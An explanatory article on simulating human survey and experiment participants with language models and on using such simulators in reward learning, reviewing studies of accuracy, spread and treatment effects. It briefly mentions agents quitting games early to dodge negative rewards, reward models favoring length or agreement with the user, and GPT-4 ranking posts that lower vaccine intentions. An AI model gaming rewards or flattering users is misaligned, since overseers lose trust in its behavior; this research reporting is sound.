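# Language models as simulated humans in behavioral science and reward learning

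## What does it mean to simulate a person with a language model, and how does that bear on learning preferences?

Simulating a person with a language model means giving the model a description of someone, asking it a question, and treating the output as an estimate of what that person would answer. Social scientists took this up in the early 2020s, largely because studies with human participants are slow and expensive. Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback also want such estimates, because they have to infer people's preferences from what they click, rate or correct. That inference requires some account of how a person with given preferences would respond.

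### How a model produces a simulated answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which can be a word or a piece of one). The teaching material in *Transformers and Large Language Models* uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*: give the model the question followed by "A: Charles", and "Darwin" should be the most probable continuation. To produce longer text, software picks a word from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

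P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each word. At zero it always picks the most probable word, and at higher settings it picks less probable words more often.

Since every probability depends on the words that came before, changing those words changes the answer. The usual procedure, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe it in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, is to put a person's background in front of the question, add any experimental condition, and ask how this type of person would respond. An invented example:

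> You are 58, work as a nurse and rent a flat in a town of 20,000 people. You own a car. Your town may bring in a charge of $5 a month to run more buses. From 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), how do you feel about this? Answer with a number:

Suppose someone also polled a few hundred real people who fit the description. The two sets of answers, also invented, might look like this:

| Answer | Model's probability | Share of real people |
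|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 58% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 2% | 20% |

The *persona* is the description at the start of the prompt. It can be a few demographic facts, as here, or a full interview. A *simulated participant* is a model that answers under a persona, and a *silicon sample* is a set of simulated participants built to match the make-up of a human population. A *digital twin* is a simulated participant built from one real person's data, such as old survey answers, and meant to answer as that person would.

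There are two obvious ways to fill in the middle column. One is to run the prompt many times and count the answers. In one experiment in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) drew 100 answers from their simulated economic agent, which they call *Homo silicus*, for each pairing of persona and scenario. The other way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "1" to "5". At a temperature of one, the sampled shares converge to these probabilities as the number of runs grows. Reading the probabilities takes less computation and is more exact, since 100 draws estimate a share near one half with a standard error of five percentage points. This method is harder to use when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the option probabilities then depend on which reasoning it produced.

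A third method is to ask the model to write down the percentages itself. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) stated a coin's bias in the prompt and asked a model to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from that bias. The model came much closer when asked for percentages or for a string of 30 flips. The same thing happened with survey and book-preference questions. Meister and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and human answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions (0.38 for the table above). GPT-4's option probabilities were off by 0.550 on average and its written percentages by 0.229. Spreading the probability evenly over the options gave 0.363.

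GPT-4 is an old model, but *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same difference between option probabilities and stated percentages. Option probabilities reflect how the model behaves but concentrate on too few answers, while stated percentages capture the shape of a group's opinion but may not match the model's behavior. Stated percentages are enough to forecast a poll. To simulate a thousand people who each have to act, a researcher needs individual draws, and would have to sample them from the stated percentages with an outside random number generator.

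The kind of model also matters. A *base model* is trained only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to act as a helpful assistant, partly on examples that people wrote and usually also through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that score higher. This further training might pull a model towards a single good answer, when a simulation needs the range of answers people give. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *SimBench*, a test of 45 models on 20 datasets of human responses. Instruction tuning improved the match on questions where most people agree and worsened it on questions that divide them.

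### Four separate achievements

In the bus example, the average answer is 3.1 in both columns, so the simulation matches the *item mean*, the average answer among real people. But the model's answers vary only half as much as the people's, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.4. A town council that saw only the averages would not learn that a fifth of these residents strongly oppose the charge.

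*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on data from economic games and personality questionnaires. Claude Opus 5 came within 0.26 human standard deviations of the human averages, the best result among the seven models examined closely, but its responses varied too little, with a standard deviation only 0.53 times the human one. Centaur-70B, which was further trained on psychology experiments, came closer to the human spread, at 0.93 times, but was further from the human averages, at 0.38 standard deviations.

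*Individual fidelity* is how well a simulation predicts the difference between a particular person's answer and the average answer. Suppose the nurse is real and answers 5. The item mean is 3.1, so the simulation has to predict her departure of 1.9. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a lack of individual fidelity. A simulator that outputs 3 for every person in the right-hand column has an average error of 1.2 points. A second simulator that draws answers at random from the true human distribution has a perfect spread, but its average error is about 1.6. Neither uses any information about individuals, yet the score favors the one with no spread. This probably partly explains why Huang and colleagues ranked Centaur-70B second at matching distributions and eighteenth at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 5, with about half the human spread, came first at predicting individuals.

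Simulations can also reproduce group behavior without accurately reproducing individual behavior. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of simulated players reproduced the overall course of human cooperation but not the full variety of human strategies or the way people's choices depend on circumstances. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) warns more generally, based on the literature, that good aggregate fit does not ensure that simulations preserve the individual-level relationships an analysis may depend on.

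The fourth achievement is predicting the *treatment effect*, the difference in average response between people who received an intervention and people who did not. Suppose half the residents first read a paragraph about a neighbor who lost her job when the buses stopped. If the simulated average is off by b₁ with the paragraph and by b₀ without it, the simulated effect is off by b₁ − b₀. A simulator that overstates support for buses by the same amount in both groups gets the effect exactly right. But two small errors in opposite directions can add up to more than the effect itself, because effects in this kind of study tend to be small.

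Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of error on the same simulated answers in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small language models missed individual answers by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as regressions fitted to human data, which missed by 23 to 24. On treatment effects, the language models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4. The three models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over, but lifelike answers from newer models are still weak evidence that the treatment effects they imply are accurate.

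### From feedback to preferences

RLHF, which helps turn a base model into an assistant, is one form of *reward learning*, which uses human feedback or behavior to infer a function that scores outcomes by how much people want them. The alternative, writing the function by hand, easily goes wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what function would suit a household robot, and mention game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards.

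What a person wants is a *latent preference*. Nobody observes it directly. What researchers see is feedback, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) take a generous view of what counts as feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Picking the better of two options counts, and so does pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off in a panic. They treat each as an observation about the reward, which makes the inference a matter of Bayes' rule:

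P(preferences | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | preferences) × P(preferences)

The last term is what one believed before seeing the feedback, and the left side is what one should believe afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. The middle term, P(feedback | preferences), is the *observation model*, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback given what the person wants.

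Another invented example shows how much the result depends on that term. A travel assistant proposes a fast, expensive train, and the user taps thumbs-up. She cares mainly about either time or money, and beforehand the two are equally likely. Suppose 80% of time-minded people would approve this proposal and 30% of money-minded people would. Then the probability that she is time-minded rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. Now suppose people often tap thumbs-up to be polite, so that the true figures are 90% and 70%. Then the same tap raises the probability only to 56%.

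The standard observation model is the *Boltzmann choice model*, in which people choose better options exponentially more often and their errors are unsystematic noise. Politeness, however, causes systematic errors because it always pushes people towards approval. A mismatch between the assumed observation model and how people really respond is called *misspecification*, and it has many possible causes besides politeness. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists gaps in raters' knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases, and identifies unreliable feedback as the reason some reward models put too much weight on an answer's length or its agreement with the user.

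More feedback does not always fix this, because different wants can lead to the same behavior. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If he plays a weak move against a computer with $700,000 at stake, he has made a mistake, but if he plays the same move against his young daughter, he may be trying to lose. We can't tell which from the moves alone. We also need a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which behavior counts as a mistake, and we can't get it from the behavior itself.

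A language model that simulates a person could serve as the observation model. A researcher can write the wants into the persona ("you care far more about saving time than saving money"), present the train as the question, and read off the probability of a thumbs-up, then repeat this with the wants reversed. The results are the two likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. A commenter under the Alignment Forum post made a similar proposal, to use a language model as the map from human reward functions to human behavior and invert it. The commenter also warned that people's real reward functions may be too complex to put into words, and that several of them may explain the same behavior.

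In the train example, only the ratio of the two probabilities (80 to 30, or 90 to 70) affects the conclusion. So the simulator has to capture how the answer changes when the person's wants change and all else stays fixed. Of the four achievements, this is closer to predicting a treatment effect than to predicting an item mean, so a good record on averages is only weak evidence that a simulator can do it.

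### Three roles for one simulator

The same software can do three quite different jobs, and it is easy to carry evidence from one over to another without noticing.

As a *research subject*, the simulator stands in for people in a study. A researcher might simulate a thousand travelers to estimate what share of real ones would accept the expensive train. The result is a claim about people, which researchers can check against human data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) endorses cautious use for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Even supporters tend not to endorse much more than this. In the Stanford article *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), the sociologist David Broska says that an experiment on human behavior "needs to ground out in human data."

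When a simulator is used as a *source of training feedback*, it gives the thumbs-up in place of a person, and the assistant learns from those ratings. A model that plays the human side of a whole conversation, either for this purpose or to test an assistant, is called a *user simulator*. Many studies of new RLHF methods use some kind of simulated feedback, which Kaufmann and colleagues attribute to the delays and variability of asking people. An advantage is that the experimenter wrote the simulated preferences and so can check whether the assistant recovered them. But no real traveler has reacted to the assistant's responses, and the assistant learns to produce whatever the simulator rates highly.

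As an *interpreter*, the simulator supplies only the observation model. When a real traveler taps, the simulator's probabilities determine how far the assistant should update its beliefs about her.

If a simulator left out politeness, a study using it would understate how many people approve of mediocre proposals, though a modest human sample would expose the error. If the simulator supplied feedback to train an assistant, the assistant would learn from simulated users who are more candid than the real ones it will meet. If the assistant used the simulator to interpret real people's feedback, it would mistake polite approval for sincere approval and grow more confident in the wrong preference each time someone was polite.

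## Do simulated people make the choices and mistakes that behavioral economics has found?

Behavioral economics studies how people's decisions depart from those of the selfish, consistent and perfectly calculating agent in economics textbooks. Over half a century, its researchers have found many such departures. For example, people turn down money to punish a stingy offer, stick with whatever arrangement is already in place, and expect a coin to land tails after a run of heads. These departures are a useful test for simulated participants because many of them are mistakes, which a model can't reproduce just by answering correctly.

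The famous experiments are probably in the models' training data, which weakens the test, so researchers often change the details. Most of the models below came out between 2022 and early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how simulations go wrong than of how large a current model's errors would be.

### Fairness, generosity and the status quo

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people in Toronto and Vancouver about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question under six one-line personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and also tried new prices of $16, $40 and $100. The personas rated each increase from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair).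 The simulated socialists and leftists objected to the original increase every time. Across all the prices, socialists' ratings were 1.4 points below those of moderates, and libertarians' were 0.9 points above. Larger increases got lower ratings.

It is hard to tell whether this reproduces the 82%, because Kahneman and his coauthors did not report their participants' politics, and changing the mix of personas could produce many different totals. The political differences are a prediction rather than a replication, since there are no human answers to compare them with. The pattern held when Horton and colleagues replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and when they had GPT-4 write scenarios meant to break it. It held less well across ten other languages, where simulated liberals were slightly more tolerant of price increases than moderates, and conservatives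 were about as tolerant as moderates.

Experiments on generosity give a cleaner comparison. In experiments that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002, one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and a stranger, such as 400 each, or 375 for herself and 750 for the stranger. In that example, 52% of people chose 400 each. Horton and colleagues gave six such choices to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from people. Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish choices, and the other three leaned towards the largest total payout. The original paper is almost certainly in the training data of all four models, but whatever they had memorized did not make their choices match people's.

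Horton and colleagues then added personas such as "You only care about your own payoff", and the models followed them almost perfectly. By itself, this only shows that the models follow instructions. The researchers next calculated which mixture of personas best fits the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with equality. They then used the mixtures to predict a harder set of games, in which one player can either settle the payouts or hand the decision to the other. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures, so the typical error, measured by its square root, fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. That is still a large error, and in several games the mixture did worse than the model without personas.

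William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people favor an option when the question presents it as the current arrangement, or status quo. One of their tasks was to split a safety budget between cars and highways. Horton and colleagues gave this task to 24 personas with different views on road safety, presenting each of the four possible splits in turn as the status quo. They could repeat the task because a model has no memory of earlier runs, whereas a human participant would soon notice the changes. All five models favored the status quo, but the size of the bias varied. Labeling an option as the status quo multiplied its odds relative to any other option by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and only 1.4 for GPT-4o.

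Their widest test used 43 models as employers who had to hire one of two applicants for a dishwasher job. In a real online labor market, a minimum wage had led employers to hire workers who were more productive, without much reducing the number of hires. The simulated employers also shifted towards applicants with more experience, by one to three months on average. The test could not show whether hiring would fall, because the prompt required the models to hire someone.

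### Crowds that know too much

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposed the Turing Experiment. It tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a study with a whole sample of people, whereas Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for one person. Each persona was just a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". A program wrote up the study as a record with gaps for the model to fill in. The researchers adjusted the wording until the model nearly always gave a usable answer, and looked at the results only afterwards, so that they could not choose a prompt based on its results.

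They tried this on OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though not every model took part in every study. Three of the four studies went well:

- the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing;
- garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but look wrong at first ("The old man the boat");
- Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone electric shocks.

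In all three, the largest model reproduced the human finding, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Aher and colleagues also wrote new garden-path sentences and a new obedience scenario, so the models could not simply repeat published results.

The fourth study was about the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so their combined guess can be close to the truth even if most individuals are far off. But most of the participants simulated by newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave exactly the right answer to questions as obscure as the melting point of aluminum (660 °C), which left few errors to cancel. The older models did not do this, and Aher and colleagues suspect that the cause is the further training that makes assistants more truthful.

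In another example, GPT-4 wrote a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. The prompt stated her age and asked for her estimates. The girl still does the arithmetic correctly, counting on her fingers and toes to divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and get 3,982 hours.

### Games of strategy

Most of the games that models do well on, including the ultimatum game, are famous. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, used a less familiar one, the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for and receive a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

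The safe request is 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which pays 39. If you expect them to think of that, your best request is 18, and so on. The request therefore shows roughly how many steps ahead a player has reasoned. People typically ask for 17, which is three steps.

In the textbook solution, the game's equilibrium, every request that players make must pay the same on average. That average is 20, because asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

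Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models between February and April 2024. Most of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, asked for 19 or 20. A player following the equilibrium strategy would do so only 15% of the time, so these models were neither human-like nor especially rational. GPT-3.5, the exception, made requests across the whole range, but they varied more than people's. The usual remedies did not work. Telling the models to reason step by step barely changed the largest ones. Further training on the human results made GPT-4o's requests resemble people's, though Gao and colleagues think it merely copied those results. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese made GPT-4's reasoning shallower and pushed GPT-3.5 towards intermediate depths.

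They also tried two variants of the game. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People choose 19 more often under this rule, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. In the other variant, people play about the same as in the original game, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their answers markedly. These failures seem more serious than missing the average request, because a simulator that reacts to the wrong changes will also get treatment effects wrong.

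Against this stands a much better result. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, simulated a study of more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 10 points if both do and 5 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S points and the other gets T. Varying S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15 gives 121 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more for the individual. The table shows how often each model cooperated and its typical gap, per game, from the human cooperation rate and from the equilibrium rate. (The gaps are square roots of the mean squared differences in the paper.)

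| | Average cooperation | Gap from people | Gap from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 31 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 25 points | 19 points |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 30 points | 43 points |

Even without personas, Llama predicts people much better than the textbook equilibrium does. Qwen's answers are close to the equilibrium, and Mistral's are close to neither the equilibrium nor people's answers. All three are small instruction-tuned models from 2024, so size can't explain the difference, and it would have been hard to guess in advance which one to use.

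The good match also took a lot of work. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared once they had Llama write out its reasoning in steps, used Qwen to discard answers with mathematical errors or contradictions, and used Qwen again to extract the choice from the rest. Discarding those answers is a slightly odd way to imitate people, because human players make such errors too and aren't excluded for them. The researchers also rewrote the instructions several times. In early runs the models often treated the games as contests and defected to beat the other player, so the researchers added that only a player's own points count. But about 30% of the original human players also seemed to be trying to beat the other player.

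Because the method involves so many choices, Llama is best tested on games that people have not played yet. Cera Palatsi and colleagues simulated 320 such games and preregistered their predictions, so that others can check them by running the games with people.

Even small changes in a question's format can change a model's answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models on games about sharing, cooperation and risk. Offering a list of options instead of an open question significantly changed the answers of all four models in about half of the games. People's generosity may also depend a little on the answer format, but a researcher who uses only one format can't tell how much it affected the result.

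### Right effects, wrong sizes

Operations management, the study of how firms run their stock, queues and supply chains, has its own behavioral experiments. Several labs had recently rerun a set of these with people, and Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave nine of them to 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They counted an effect as reproduced if it went in the same direction as in people and was significant at the 1% level. Most effects met this standard, and Llama-70B reproduced 12 out of 13.

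The standard is easier to meet than it sounds. In one experiment, participants forecast the next value in a series, and researchers measure how far each forecast moves towards the latest figure. The forecast should not move in a perfectly stable series, where the latest figure is pure noise, but it should move 94% of the way in a very unstable one.

| | Stable series | Unstable series |
|---|---|---|
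| Best possible | 0% | 94% |
| People | 59% | 89% |
| Llama-70B | 36% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 33% |

People overreact in the stable series and underreact slightly in the unstable one. GPT-4 does too, so both effects count as reproduced. But its overreaction is about a quarter of the human one, and its underreaction is 12 times as large as the human one. GPT-4's behavior can be described more simply as reacting weakly in both series. Anyone who used it to estimate how badly managers misjudge demand would wrongly conclude that they do worse when demand is unstable.

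The models' answers also varied too little. In a classic stocking problem, a shopkeeper must order goods before knowing the demand. People order too little of high-profit goods and too much of low-profit ones, and nearly all the models did the same. But human orders varied widely, while even the strongest models' orders clustered around a few values. Zhang and colleagues think the overall mismatch comes mainly from this lack of spread rather than from a wrong average.

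The models were worst at reproducing human behavior when several participants had to draw conclusions from what the others did. In one experiment, buyers see a queue and decide whether to join it. If some of the other buyers know how good the product is, a longer wait suggests a better product. People are less willing to join when the wait is short and more willing when it is long, but no model reproduced both effects. The GPT models became more cautious when the wait was short but no more willing to join when it was long.

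### Preferences and beliefs

The results so far look mixed, with some models too rational and others not rational enough. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat clearer pattern by separating human biases in preferences (what people want and how they weigh risk and delay) from those in beliefs (what people think is true or likely).

They collected 16 classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 each question 100 times. They classified an answer as rational if it followed expected utility theory (for preferences) or the laws of probability (for beliefs), as human-like if it was irrational in the way that most people are, and as "other" if it was neither.

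In one preference question, you have received $1,000 and can either take another $500 for certain or flip a coin for another $1,000. Most people take the $500. Now suppose that you have received $2,000 and must either give up $500 for certain or flip a coin and lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people flip the coin. Both situations offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but people treat gains and losses differently. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched in the same way in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never did.

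The belief questions cover errors such as the gambler's fallacy (thinking a coin is "due" to land tails after a run of heads) and base rate neglect (ignoring how common something is to begin with). All four of these large models answered correctly on the gambler's fallacy every time. The table counts the questions on which clearly more than half of a model's answers were of the given kind.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
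|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference questions with human-like answers (of 6) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Belief questions with rational answers (of 10) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The differences between model generations show the same pattern. Human-like answers to the preference questions were 27 percentage points more common in the newer large models than in the older models, and rational answers to the belief questions were 41 points more common. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for ten. Within the same generation, larger models gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones on preferences and more on beliefs. These figures are rough because there were only six preference questions and four model families, but the contrast between preferences and beliefs is big enough to take seriously.

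Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test either. Newer models have had more training on human ratings, which might make their preferences more like people's. They have also had more data and computing power, which might help them work out what is true. Memorization of the published studies probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the belief questions are just as famous as the preference questions, yet the models' answers to them moved away from the human ones.

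Two more realistic tasks gave mixed results. In the first, the models forecast the next values of a randomly varying quantity from a chart. People tend to think that such movements last longer than they do. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made this mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly avoided it when forecasting one step ahead. But these larger models also made it when forecasting five steps ahead, or when the prompt explained how the numbers arose. The same explanation makes no difference to people.

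In the second task, the models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of the chart show gains. Bini and colleagues report that larger models are more human-like in this respect, which is true relative to the smaller models. But only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such stocks, according to the summed coefficients in their main regression. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested slightly less in them, the opposite of what people do, though this reversal was weaker than in the smaller models.

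The distinction between preferences and beliefs isn't clean either. One of the six preference questions tests whether people give too much weight to small probabilities, as they do when they buy lottery tickets. None of the four large models gave the human answer even once. Horton and colleagues found something similar with an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, in which participants price a set of 100 boxes, some containing money. In one version they receive the contents of a random box, and in the other the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk, only arithmetic. Oprea's participants overpaid for small chances of a gain and underpaid for large ones in both versions, and he attributed these errors to complexity rather than risk.

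Simulated participants run on the weaker models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) made the human mistake in both versions. Those run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the arithmetically correct price, but they made the mistake too when the persona included the words "you are very bad at math". Perhaps whether a question looks like a calculation matters more than whether it is about preferences or beliefs, since capable models tend to do the calculation. That would also fit the result for the melting point of aluminum, which has one correct answer to look up.

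The math persona is promising, but it is unclear whether it produces the right amount of error. Horton and colleagues searched the literature and found no well-established link between mathematical ability and this full pattern of choices. The models may have learned something true about people that nobody has measured, or they may be reproducing a stereotype.

Vaguer personas have much less effect. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as a real-world retail investor, the share of human-like answers to the preference questions rose by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points. Oddly, when they gave the models a summary of the biases that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described and told them to avoid those biases, the share of human-like answers to three related questions rose by 20 points.

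### The same answer every time

"Human-like" in these results means that a model gave the answer most people give, not that it gave it as often as people do. Across the four large models, all 100 runs fell into the same category in 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question. Human participants are never this unanimous. Horton and colleagues found the same uniformity in the snow shovel experiment, where about half of the combinations of price and political persona produced 100 identical answers.

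In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to try to rerun 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs, so they could not do the planned analysis. They call this the "correct answer" effect, though the questions concerned politics, economic preferences and moral philosophy, on which people disagree. In one follow-up, changing the persona's demographic details did not shift the answer, and in another, most answers stayed the same when the options came in a different order. Of the eight studies they could analyze, three replicated.

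The lack of variation also distorts estimates of effects. Suppose a new wording raises the share of people who accept an offer from 45% to 55%. A simulator that always gives the majority answer would show a rise from 0% to 100%, ten times the true effect. If the wording raises the share from 60% to 80%, the same simulator would show no effect, because the majority accepts in both cases. A simulator can therefore give the right majority answer to every question and still be badly wrong about how much the responses differ between questions.

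Raising the temperature helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that it spread out the simulated orders in the stocking problem and brought them closer to the human distribution. But above a temperature of about 1.5, the models often stopped producing usable answers. Random variation is also a poor substitute for the differences between people, which come partly from wanting different things. A person who is cautious in one decision is often cautious in the next, but independent random draws lack this consistency.

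### Does a more capable model make a better stand-in?

More capable models are mostly better at reproducing the direction of an effect. In the operations experiments, the smallest Llama model reproduced 4 of the 13 effects and the largest reproduced 12. Models most reliably reproduce the direction of effects in decisions that one person makes alone, such as favoring the status quo or ordering too little of a profitable product. Results from games are less reliable, and newer models aren't always better at them. In the money request game, GPT-4 was further from human depth of reasoning than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 wasn't a good match either.

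More capable models simulate people less accurately when the human finding is an error that the models no longer make. Developers try to make models better at facts and probability, so this problem should grow. A model from late 2026 would probably answer all ten belief questions correctly by default. A researcher who wanted to simulate the people who get them wrong would have to reintroduce the errors, but the retail investor persona had no significant effect on the answers to these questions.

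Models show less sign of progress in matching the spread of human answers. Even Claude Opus 5's answers had only about half the human spread in the BehaviorBench tests.

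## Can simulated participants predict the effect of an experiment?

Much of behavioral science studies what changes people's answers. A town council might have five leaflets in favor of the bus charge and want to know which one would raise support most. To simulate this, a researcher writes a few hundred personas that match the town's population and has the model answer the survey question as each persona, first without a leaflet in the prompt and then with it. The predicted treatment effect is the average answer with the leaflet minus the average answer without it. The researcher can reuse the same personas for every leaflet, whereas in an experiment with real people, each group reads one leaflet or none.

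There is more than one way to compare the predicted effects with the human ones, and the choice matters a lot. In this invented example, the effects are in points on a 100-point scale of support:

| Leaflet about | True effect | Doubled prediction | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor who lost her job | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Air quality | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Traffic jams | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The cost of running a car | 1 | 2 | 2 |
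| The history of the bus company | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Average error* | – | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The doubled predictions have a correlation of 1 with the true effects, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A council that relied on them would pick the best leaflet. But their average error is 2 points, the same as predicting no effect for every leaflet. Predicting 2 points for every leaflet gives a smaller error, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Halving the doubled predictions would make them perfect, but the council would need some human results to know to do so.

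### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that the procedure works is a test that Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published in *Nature* in July 2026. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, meaning they recorded their plans before seeing the results. Preregistration makes it harder to hide disappointing results, so this collection is probably a fairer test than a set of journal articles would be.

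Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample of Americans in each condition and compared the averages. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, a fairly demanding standard because pooling cancels out some of the individual forecasters' errors. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. With that correlation, a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for about 72% of the variation in the real effects.

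GPT-4 might have read about some of these experiments, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were unpublished and not online when its training data ended. The correlation was still high (0.90 in the working paper, slightly above the overall figure), so memorized results can't be the main explanation. Predictions from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also correlated well with the real effects. That helps with a problem the economist Steve Bickley raised in a commentary on the study, that companies can change or retire their models and leave other researchers unable to repeat the work.

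The predictions were much less accurate about the size of the effects. GPT-4 systematically overestimated them, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who plans for twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people required. An experiment meant to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29% chance.

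Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments on the same outcome. The correlations across their 606 effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Part of the drop may occur because true effects vary less within a megastudy, which lowers the correlation even if the prediction errors stay the same size. Suppose a simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, as they might across experiments on unrelated topics, the correlation is 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point, as they might across 20 similar messages about vaccination, the correlation is 0.45. This is a problem because people would want to use a simulator to choose between similar messages.

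Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone, so its errors were at least partly different from people's. Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The researchers also found that GPT-4 could be misused to help identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank them.

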